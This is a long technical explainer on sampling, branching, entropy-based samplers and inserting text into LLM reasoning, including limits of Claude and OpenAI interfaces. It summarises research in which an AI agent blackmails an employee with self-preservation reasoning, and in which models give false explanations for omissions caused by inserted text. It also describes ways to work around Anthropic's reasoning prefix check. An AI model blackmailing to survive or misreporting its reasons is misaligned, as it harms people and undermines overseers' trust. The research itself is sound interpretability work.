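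Scoring one fixed text misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were still accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the test took at least a million replies.

Small risks add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. All these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which fails if someone adapts their prompts to defeat the model. The forecasts can also be wrong without an adversary, because they are based on ten data points.

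### Do sampled frequencies match the model's probabilities?

Counting replies measures the probability of a reply under the server's settings, including its temperature, T. If the reply is a single token, a caller who knows T can correct for it by raising each frequency to the power T and rescaling to sum to 1. This doesn't work for longer replies, because the server rescales the probabilities separately at every position. Callers also can't recover the probabilities of tokens that a top_p limit removes. The provider's default settings are the right ones, though, for estimating what ordinary users will see.

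The sample-size formulas also assume that each reply is an independent draw. Small numerical differences between identical calls have little effect on that independence, but a watermark can affect it much more.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Anthropic announced one on 14 August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. On 3 November, Anthropic wrote in its release notes that Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 now carried it. The support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists it for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

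Some watermarks change the probabilities directly. In one common design, the server uses the key and the preceding words to select part of the vocabulary, then adds a fixed amount to the logits of those tokens. If the selection after "The soup is" includes "cold" and "gone", adding 2 to their logits raises the probability of "cold" from 24% to 64%. Repeating the prompt repeats the selection, so taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the 64%, not of the model's original 24%.

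Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a different design, which uses the key and a few preceding words to choose each word, in place of a random number. Across many different contexts, each word should still appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply, but repeating a single prompt keeps the context the same.

In the simplest version of this design, the key and the words "The soup is" always produce the same number. If that number is 0.70, the server picks "cold" every time, and a caller who counts the replies will conclude that "cold" has a probability of 100%. The numbers for the following tokens are fixed too, so the whole reply repeats. Thirty thousand requests would then provide only one independent sample, so the 3/n bound would not apply.

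Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind that keeps some ordinary randomness. The server draws several candidate tokens at random and uses the key to choose among them. Suppose it draws two, and the key favours "cold" and "gone" over "hot" and "ready" in this context. "Cold" would then appear 41% of the time instead of 24%. The differences would average out across many contexts, because the key favours different words in each, but they would not average out across repeats of one prompt. The published method uses many rounds of this selection, which can make the distortion larger.

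A watermark would not bias the count if the server mixed a fresh random value into each request, but a detector would then need a way to recover that value. Anthropic's explanations do not cover repeated identical requests, so it is unclear how much this problem affects Claude.

A caller can partly test for the watermark on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several older models. Anthropic warns that text from these models may not carry the watermark if the caller changes the temperature from its default. A caller could collect one set of replies at the default temperature and another just below it, then compare the counts. A large difference would suggest a watermark, because such a small change in temperature should have almost no effect by itself. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that there is no watermark, because the second set might carry it too.

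Newer Claude models reject any change to the temperature, but a caller could ask them to begin each reply with a different reference number, so that the words just before the answer vary. Changing an earlier part of the prompt might not help, because the watermark uses only the last few words. The reference number slightly changes the prompt, so this method measures a slightly different probability.

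The distortion is small when the model is nearly certain. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can come next, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Counts of one-word factual answers should therefore be fairly safe from distortion. The risk is greater for open-ended replies, where many words are plausible at each position and an early choice can determine whether the behaviour appears.

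## Branching: continuing from a token the model did not choose

Branching means going back to a point in a generation, substituting another token and letting the model continue from there. If the model wrote "The soup is hot" and "cold" had a probability of 24%, branching keeps "The soup is", puts "cold" next and generates the rest. Repeated sampling can show that a shop's AI assistant promises a refund in one reply out of fifty, but finding which word in the reply led to the promise requires branching.

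A top-k list shows that "cold" was available but not what would have followed it. Sampling several complete answers shows continuations, but each answer starts from the beginning and soon differs in wording from the others. Even if the model gave each of the first 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, only about one new answer in 1.4 billion would repeat them all. A caller therefore can't rely on resampling to produce the same 200 tokens with a different 201st.

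Beam search, which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues adapted to look for memorised passages, also extends several partial texts at once. It is designed to find probable texts, so it keeps only the few with the highest total probability. With branching, the caller chooses the alternative and follows it however improbable it is.

To branch, the caller needs the exact text up to the fork, including any reasoning, because every later probability depends on it. The interface must also accept that text as the model's own unfinished output and continue it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can meet both requirements.

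### Entropix and the decision at every token

In 2024 a developer known as xjdr attracted wide attention with Entropix, an open-source sampler. A sampler is the part of the software that picks each token after the model computes the probabilities. Entropix replaced this part without changing the model.

Before picking a token, Entropix calculates the entropy of the distribution and its varentropy, which measures how much the negated logprobs vary around their average. If H is the entropy, the varentropy is

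V = Σ p(i) [−ln p(i) − H]²

Two distributions can have similar entropy and very different varentropy.

| Distribution | Entropy | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0 |
| One token at 0.9 and ten at 0.01 each | 0.56 | 1.82 |

When two tokens are equally likely, both have a negated logprob of 0.69, which is also the average, so the varentropy is 0. In the other distribution, the leading token has a negated logprob of 0.11 and the rest have 4.61. The average weighted by probability is 0.56, so the varentropy is 0.9 × (0.11 − 0.56)² + 0.1 × (4.61 − 0.56)², or 1.82.

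Entropix has four responses, which *What is entropix doing?*, a blog post about the project, explains as follows.

| Entropy | Varentropy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Take the most probable token |
| Low | High | Branch: follow several tokens and keep the most promising path |
| High | Low | Insert a prompt to think further |
| High | High | Draw again |

Varentropy is calculated only from the distribution for the next token, so it contains no information about later ones. The post nevertheless describes it as the landscape around the current position, which could point the way to a more certain one. Varentropy is also zero whenever the probability is split evenly between tokens, so Entropix would never branch at an even choice between "yes" and "no", an obvious place to try both.

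For this method, the software has to read each distribution before choosing which token to append, and it sometimes appends text the model didn't generate. An ordinary API returns the logprobs only after the server has sampled the token. If the API accepts prefill, a caller can request one token at a time and send back the text so far, but a 500-token answer then takes 500 requests.

A top-20 list also gives a poor estimate of varentropy, because squaring puts a large weight on improbable tokens. In the earlier example, the unlisted tokens held 3% of the probability and would contribute between about 0.6 and 5.7 to the varentropy.

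The evidence for Entropix was anecdotal. In the best-known example, a model with one billion parameters correctly answered that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, which many larger models got wrong, by adding 0.1 to each number and comparing 10 with 9.21. A random guess between two numbers is right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence for the sampler.

### Branching where the model is uncertain

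Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a version of the idea on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their program branches when entropy and varentropy are both high, where Entropix would draw again. It works in four steps:

1. Copy the model's stored intermediate results at the uncertain token, so that the branches don't have to process the earlier text again.
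2. Start a branch from each of the five most probable tokens and extend it, usually to the end of the sentence.
3. Ask another model to pick the best branch.
4. Continue from that branch until the next uncertain token.

The judge was either a general 70-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score reasoning steps. Branching raised accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons across three models, four question sets and two judges. The largest gain was about 4.6 percentage points, from 31.25% to 35.80% on questions from a professional finance exam. Many of the other gains were between one and two points, and one point on the set of 500 competition problems is only five questions.

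The baseline always took the most probable token and had no judge. A one-billion-parameter model with a judge 70 times its size could improve even if the program branched at random tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of branching at uncertain tokens.

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, dropped varentropy and used entropy alone to decide where to branch. An external model again ranked the branches. The method improved accuracy by 22.6% over standard generation. On mathematics problems, it scored higher than beam search and ran 31% to 75% faster.

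*EAGer* (ICML 2026) compares branching with generating every answer separately. If ten answers share their first 300 tokens, a branching program generates those tokens once instead of ten times. *EAGer* branches only at high-entropy tokens and uses the saved computation on harder problems. It used 64% fewer tokens than generating answers separately and improved pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right, by 12%. When the program could also see the correct answers, as it can during training, the improvement reached 37%.

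A higher pass@k doesn't help a user decide which attempt to trust. The same problem affects the most striking results in this line of work. In *Think Twice Before You Write*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the model finish a solution, cut the text just before its highest-entropy tokens and restarted from those points. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 84.2% to 99.6% on GSM8K and from 45.0% to 97.5% on 40 problems from a harder mathematics competition.

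The program checked finished solutions for correctness, and the results give the number of attempts needed to reach a correct one, up to 23 for a single problem. If every competition problem had a 45% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts without branching would solve 95% of them. The true figure would be lower because problems vary in difficulty, but a fair comparison would still set branching against several ordinary attempts rather than one.

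He and colleagues also ran GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 75% to 98.25%. OpenAI's chat interface treats a partial answer as a finished turn, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o continued that answer or wrote a new reply after it.

### Finding the token that changed the outcome

An investigator can also use branching to inspect an answer after the model has written it. The investigator keeps the text up to a chosen point, generates many continuations and counts the final answers. If keeping one more token changes the counts sharply, that token changed the likely outcome.

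Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this method on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's older completions interface. At each position they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them.

To answer one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Over the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the model named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on almost every continuation gave her as the final answer. The estimated confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the start and nearly 100% at the end.

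The researchers used a statistical test to find such sudden changes in about 30 or more answers per task.

| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Chance of avoiding every fork |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Factual questions with several steps (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
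| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 27% |
| Tracking a coin as people flip it | 0% | 20% |

The last column estimates the chance of generating a whole answer without drawing an alternative token that would have led to very different outcomes. This chance can be low even when the answer itself has no sudden change, because small risks add up. If there is a 1% chance of drawing such a token at each of 150 positions, the chance of avoiding them all is only 22%.

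Some of the forks were at tokens that look unimportant. In one arithmetic problem, the likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". A reader of a coloured display would probably dismiss the choice as a matter of style.

### Which sentences in a reasoning trace matter

Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so researchers often resample from the start of each sentence instead of each token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with an open 14-billion-parameter model, a smaller version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and they generated 100 continuations from each sentence they studied.

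The importance of a sentence is the difference it makes to the distribution of final answers. Let q(a) be the probability of answer a when the sentence is present and p(a) its probability when the model has written something different in that place. The measure is

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

D is zero if the sentence makes no difference, and 0.18 if the model is right 60% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. The comparison isn't informative when resampling produces the same sentence in other words, so Bogdan and colleagues counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning.

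Earlier work used a test that interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, which takes less compute than resampling. Sentences that carry out calculations have the largest effect in that test, but under resampling the most important sentences are those that set a plan or turn back from an earlier step.

This can happen in one of the problems, which is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, because each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the model then starts to check by converting the number to decimal. An answer forced at that moment would still be 20, so this step looks unimportant. But most full continuations would carry out the check and reach 19.

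*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a safety test in which an AI agent can blackmail an employee, Kyle, over an affair. The agent's reasoning sometimes includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which observers have read as its motive. The researchers took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

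A model may return to an idea after an investigator removes it once, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other kind of sentence. The importance of these statements was only 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. For an outcome with a 50% probability, 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of roughly two to four percentage points.

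This is good evidence that the written statements about survival did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive itself, because something can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Another experiment in the same paper shows this. The researchers gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the first part of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint.

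The more of this reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The effect usually built up gradually, not from a single sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, judging by the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often with the hint.

*Thought Branches* also compares ways of changing the reasoning. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options at points where the model was heading towards blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other models or other traces had almost no effect on the final decision. When the researchers instead resampled at the same point and kept a sentence the model generated with the intended meaning, some insertions eliminated the blackmail entirely. Of the model's own sentences, 11% had no effect on the text that followed, compared with 25% of the handwritten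 ones. An investigator who tests only a handwritten sentence could therefore wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference.

### Imitating branching with prefill

A caller who doesn't run the model can imitate branching if the interface offers both logprobs and prefill. vgel (2025), in *logitloom*, provides a browser tool that automates this. In the soup example, it would work like this:

1. Send the prompt and read the top-k list for the next token, which includes "hot" and "cold".
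2. Send the prompt again with "The soup is cold" as prefill.
3. Read the logprobs of the continuation and repeat from any token in it.

The tool draws the results as a tree. The user sets its depth, the number of alternatives at each position and a minimum probability for each alternative. These limits are necessary because trees grow quickly. With three alternatives at each position, a tree four tokens deep has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes.

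In May 2025 vgel recommended DeepSeek-V3 through DeepSeek's own API, which then offered both features. DeepSeek R1 didn't work because that API returned no logprobs for it. The tool could also use base models through interfaces that simply continue the given text.

Continuing from a prefill only approximates branching at a token. An API usually accepts prefill as text and converts it into tokens again, and the new tokens may not match those the model generated. In many vocabularies, a space is part of the same token as the word that follows it, so a prefill that ends in a space gives the model a token sequence it would rarely produce. Some characters, including many emoji, take several tokens. If the branch point falls inside one, the prefill ends with an incomplete character, which can't be sent as ordinary text. Software that submits token numbers directly avoids both problems.

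A more serious failure occurs if the server adds the chat template's end-of-turn marker after the prefill. The model then treats "The soup is cold" as a complete message and starts a new one. The result may still read like a continuation, so a caller should first test the interface with a prefill that stops mid-word.

Hidden reasoning is the hardest obstacle. A model might conclude in its reasoning that a customer should get no refund, then write "No". Replacing "No" with "Yes" leaves that conclusion in place, so the model may contradict itself or change course within a sentence. The choice that decided the answer was probably made in the reasoning, which the caller can't read or truncate. If the interface drops the reasoning when it accepts a prefill, the continuation starts from a different context. On the models covered by Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response*, prefill worked only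 with extended thinking turned off.

### What a full map costs

Branching at every position of even a short answer takes many output tokens. For a 500-token answer, five alternatives per position and ten samples of each make 25,000 generations. Each generation has to produce on average about half the answer, or 250 tokens, so the total is about 6 million output tokens.

At Claude Fable 5.2's December 2026 price, that would cost about $250 if the model allowed branching. Each request would also resend the prompt and the text before the fork. With a 500-token prompt, this would add about 19 million input tokens, or $150 at full price. Those tokens would cost about $4 at the price that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists for input the server has recently stored.

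With ten samples, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a jump from 10% to 90%, but not one from 40% to 60%. A hundred samples reduce the margin to about 10 points but cost ten times as much.

Most studies therefore test fewer places. Bigelow and colleagues skipped alternatives with a probability below 5%, which kept each answer to about a million tokens, or $2. Resampling by sentence also reduces the number of tokens, but long reasoning traces still require many. A single trace in *Thought Anchors* would take about 30 million tokens, given 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences and, on average, half of the 4,208 tokens still to generate.

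Macar and colleagues used a design that took less compute to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. One continuation gives almost no information about the effect of one sentence, but the average over a group is much more reliable. For example, sentences that called a candidate overqualified were among the strongest influences towards rejection.

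### What remains possible on Claude

In late 2026, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards returned an error if a request ended with a partial assistant message (a prefill), while earlier models still accepted one, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Anthropic says it made this change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary.

The company lists replacements for those uses, such as direct instructions to skip an introduction and a setting that enforces a required format. None of them is branching. The closest, meant for interrupted replies, is to quote the end of the reply in a user message and ask Claude to continue. The quoted text is then part of the user's message instead of the model's own, so the probabilities of what follows can differ. The model may also repeat or revise the quoted passage.

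Without logprobs, a caller has to guess the alternatives or find them by repeated sampling, even on the Claude models that accept prefill.

Callers can still branch between turns by writing or changing a complete assistant message earlier in the conversation and asking for the next one. They can also return a different tool result, such as an empty set of search results, and compare what the model does. But the newest models tie their hidden reasoning to everything before it, so after such a change the caller has to leave out any later reasoning.

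To branch between turns without editing anything, the caller can request the same turn many times, keep a reply that contains the alternative of interest and continue the conversation from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the model can use its earlier reasoning if the caller returns each turn exactly as the API produced it, so the encrypted reasoning behind the chosen reply remains usable. If an assistant refuses a refund in 5% of its replies, finding one refusal takes 20 requests on average, which cost about 90 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 at 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each.

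This method also avoids the weakness of handwritten text, because the model wrote the whole reply. But a reply that refuses the refund will also differ from the others in its wording and hidden reasoning, so the caller can't tell whether the refusal or another difference changed the rest of the conversation.

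## Inserting reasoning and pausing for the user

Branching replaces one token with another that the model could have chosen. A caller may also want to insert text or pause generation. Inserted text is added partway through the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the text itself. A pause stops generation at a point of uncertainty until a person has answered a question.

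Suppose a shop's AI assistant is working out whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The shop's software could insert "The receipt is from 3 May" into the assistant's reasoning. If the assistant is unsure of the date, the software could instead pause it and ask the customer.

A new instruction in the next turn has a different effect, because the reply is already complete and the model treats the instruction as the user's. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an instruction to leave Lincoln out of a list in either the user's message or the model's own reasoning. It led to reasoning such as "The user wants me to exclude Lincoln" in the first case and to "I should avoid Lincoln" in the second.

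A pause also differs from a question the model generates on its own, because outside software triggers the pause. The software can therefore catch cases where the model is uncertain but would have continued generating text.

### Prolonging the reasoning with "Wait"

Software that runs an open model can stop it after any token, append text and let it continue. It can also end the reasoning by appending the closing marker. Ronacher notes that DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, turns reasoning off by placing that marker at the start of the reply.

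Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of insertion in *s1* to control how long a model reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked examples. To shorten the reasoning, their software appended the closing marker once the model reached a token limit. To lengthen it, the software replaced the model's closing marker with "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

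On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, repeatedly inserting "Wait" raised the number of correct answers from 15 (50.0%) to 17 (56.7%). The gains levelled off at about six repetitions, and discarding the marker too often could send the model into a loop. The researchers also compared different insertions, each used twice.

| Text inserted | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
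|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops when it chooses | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker discarded, nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" scored only one AIME problem higher than "Hmm", so there is little evidence for preferring it. Discarding the marker without adding anything lowered two of the three scores, which suggests that extra length alone doesn't help.

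*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending "Wait" sometimes improved performance, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference. The answer barely changed on most problems, and the model alternated between answers on some. The paper attributes most of the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy in this method to the other intervention, cutting the reasoning short.

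### Using entropy to decide when to stop

A fixed token limit wastes tokens on easy problems and may cut off hard ones. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use the closing marker to test whether more reasoning is still changing the model's answer:

1. Let the model write a paragraph of reasoning.
2. Append the closing marker and "Final answer:" to a copy of the text, and calculate the entropy of the next token.
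3. Update a running estimate of how much this entropy has varied recently.
4. If the variation is below a threshold, close the reasoning and let the model answer. Otherwise, continue the original reasoning without the marker.

Suppose a model is choosing between the answers 19 and 20, each a single token. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If a later check raises the probability of 19 to 95%, it falls to 0.20. With E as the latest entropy, the running mean M and variance V are

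M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

An α of about 0.2 worked well in the paper's experiments. At that value, the estimate mostly reflects the last five readings. Each reading takes about as much compute as generating one extra token. Compared with fixed token limits, the method used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without reducing accuracy.

The rule stops the model once its entropy is stable, even if the entropy isn't low. A model that remained evenly split between two answers would have a steady entropy of 0.69 nats, and the rule would eventually stop it. In the experiments, the more common failure was that the entropy never settled. This happened on many GPQA science questions that the model couldn't solve, and the model reasoned until it reached the token limit. Wang and colleagues measured savings on GPQA only for questions that the model eventually solved.

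A different model from the one reasoning can calculate the entropy. A local model with 4 billion parameters did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading its reasoning as it arrived. On each of the three AIME problems shown, stopping at the point the local model found would have saved at least a minute. This method needs no logprobs from the provider, but it needs the full reasoning, which Anthropic returned for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but does not return for its newest models.

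### Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Insertion can also test whether a model relies on what it has written. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the new final answer was wrong. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on two kinds of arithmetic.

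| Task | Error in a number or operation | False statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Harder multi-step arithmetic (BIG-Bench Hard) | 64.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu conclude that models rely on written reasoning more when a task is hard for them. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. The second figure needs care because, on the harder arithmetic in the table, numerical errors spread more than three times as often as verbal ones. But on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical errors spread in fewer than 20% of cases. A rate as high as 64.5% seems to require both a hard problem and an error in the calculation itself.

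After an error is inserted into its reasoning, a model can still reach the right answer by redoing the calculation from the question and the earlier correct steps, which remain in the context. A right answer therefore doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect. Jia and Mu point out that the test also can't show whether the written steps match the computation inside the network.

Jia and Mu's results for a reasoning model are harder to interpret. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, errors spread in only 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. But the steps they changed were in the answer that follows the reasoning, so the model may already have had the correct result in its context.

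Hao and colleagues inserted text into the reasoning of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists that almost always include one specific item, such as Albert Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted text was an instruction to leave that item out, with either a hostile reason ("I hate human") or a mild one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

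| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, mild reason | Admitted hostile reason | Admitted mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models often gave an unrelated explanation, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The admission rates cover all 30,000 insertions, including those where the reply still listed the item and there was no omission to explain. This makes the rates too low, mainly for DeepSeek R1.

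These insertions had a large effect, but the handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues added to the blackmail scenario had almost none. One likely reason is that Hao and colleagues inserted a direct order about the answer, while Macar and colleagues inserted doubts and ethical concerns that the model could ignore. The Einstein result shows that text in the reasoning can determine an answer, but it is weak evidence of how much a typical sentence of the model's own reasoning contributes.

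Insertion tests also assume that the model treats the added text as its own. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered half of the reasoning texts and warned the models that changes were possible. The models' accuracy at telling altered from unaltered reasoning was mostly only modestly above chance (50%), even when half of the reasoning was missing. Without the warning, it was no better than chance. The models did better at locating an irrelevant step. When told that one was present, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of exam questions.

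Stronger models may detect inserted text more often. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models earlier output that contradicted their usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected this in 9% to 35% of cases and raised no false alarms. Models also often drifted back towards their usual behaviour. If an insertion has no effect, the model may therefore have detected that it didn't write the text. Resampling until the model writes a suitable sentence itself largely avoids this problem.

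### Adding new facts while the model reasons

The most practical insertion for users is a correction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave open models mathematics and programming problems with a wrong or missing detail. They stopped each model partway through its reasoning, inserted the correct detail and let it continue. In one problem, a jury's scores ran from 0 to y, and the correction changed the lower limit to 1.

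Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model's reasoning expressed doubt about the update and often went back to the original problem. One fix was to add a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the drop on the two easier mathematics sets but not on competition problems or programming. Ending the reasoning and inserting the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than inserting it with that sentence.

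Wu and colleagues also tested interruptions that added no information. When they closed the reasoning early, some models kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. When they inserted a request to answer faster, models sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. Software can insert a closing marker at any token, but the model may keep reasoning after it.

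The researchers couldn't run these tests on closed models. They instead asked GPT-5.4 mini to write its reasoning in a labelled part of the visible answer, but they don't regard this as equivalent to interrupting its actual reasoning.

### Encrypted reasoning and the prefix check

To insert a sentence into a model's reasoning, a caller needs the original text and an interface that lets the model continue from an edited version. OpenAI and Anthropic provide neither, since callers get only summaries and encrypted copies of the reasoning.

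Anthropic returns each stretch of reasoning as a "thinking block". If the block comes without a summary and the caller types a sentence into the empty field, the server ignores that sentence, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Editing a summary wouldn't change the reasoning either, because a separate model writes the summary and the reasoning model never receives it.

A caller could still try to change what surrounds the reasoning. Anthropic restricts this on its newest models with a prefix check, introduced to make distillation harder. The check ties each thinking block to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the server returns an error, unless the caller has chosen to have it drop the affected blocks and let the model answer without that reasoning.

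The check covers the following models and accounts, according to Anthropic in late 2026. The cut-off is 00:00 UTC on 31 August 2026.

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts | Reasoning also tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Checked | Not checked | No |
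| Claude Opus 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked | Yes |

The same dates apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's developer documentation also lists Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models with the check, but gives no cut-off for accounts. Where reasoning is tied to an account, the server silently drops reasoning blocks from any unlinked account.

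An investigator with an older account can therefore still run one informative test on the four models in the lower rows. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had shaped and put it into a prompt without the hint. On these Claude models, the investigator could remove a hint from an earlier message, send back the encrypted reasoning that followed it, and see whether the hint still affects the next answer. The investigator could not read the reasoning or move only part of it.

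On Fable 5.2, changing an earlier message always costs the reasoning that came after it. To separate the two effects, an investigator could compare three versions of a conversation:

- the original, with its reasoning;
- a version with a trivial change to the system prompt, which makes the server drop the reasoning;
- a version with both the trivial change and the edited message.

The difference between the first two versions shows the effect of losing the reasoning, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the edit.

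Anyone can still add to the end of a conversation without failing the check. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temporary system messages and a separate effort level for each message as options for Fable 5.1. A caller can also turn off reasoning on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the equivalent setting removes the reasoning before the answer but keeps short progress updates between tool calls. Researchers can use these two settings to compare a model with and without reasoning from the start of a response, but not to reproduce the experiments that close the reasoning after a chosen paragraph.

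### Stopping a local model when it is unsure

A true pause requires a signal of doubt, a way to stop at the token where the signal appears, and a way to resume from the same text with the user's answer added. All three are possible on a local model. The next token depends only on the text so far, so the software can save the text and wait as long as necessary before generating another token.

Kellogg published a simple version, *Entrapix*, in 2024. It is a modified copy of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Entrapix borrows the entropy and varentropy measures from Entropix, but when both are high it stops the generation instead of sampling again. The response gives "trap" as the reason for stopping, so the application can detect that the model didn't finish normally.

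Kellogg built it for an app that organises people's notes, which are often so cryptic that even their writers later forget what they meant. When the model stops on such a note, the app asks the user a clarifying question. Kellogg expected other developers would more often search for different documents and try again.

Entrapix supplies the signal and stops generation. The application must then either start again with the user's answer in the prompt or send the partial text back for the model to continue.

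Kellogg did not report how often the stops were useful, and his own example shows a weakness. Llama 3.1 was asked how much energy the information in a bowling ball would need to escape a black hole, and the program stopped it after two sentences and the word "However,". Many words can naturally follow "However,", so the entropy there may have reflected the choice of wording more than confusion about physics. Even if only 1% of harmless positions exceed the thresholds, a 300-token answer has a 95% chance of at least one unnecessary stop.

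Entrapix could also make the opposite error: like Entropix, it would miss an even split between "yes" and "no", where a question might be most useful. Measuring entropy after an inserted closing marker might work better, because that entropy relates to the answer instead of the next word of the reasoning. Questions where it never settled would be natural places to ask for help, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

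### Adding a message while GPT-6 works

On most commercial interfaces, a caller can't add anything until the response ends or the model requests a tool. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes an exception for the GPT-6 family, available in late 2026 over a connection that stays open in both directions. A user might ask for a project plan and then, while the model is working, add that one developer must be able to finish the project in two weeks.

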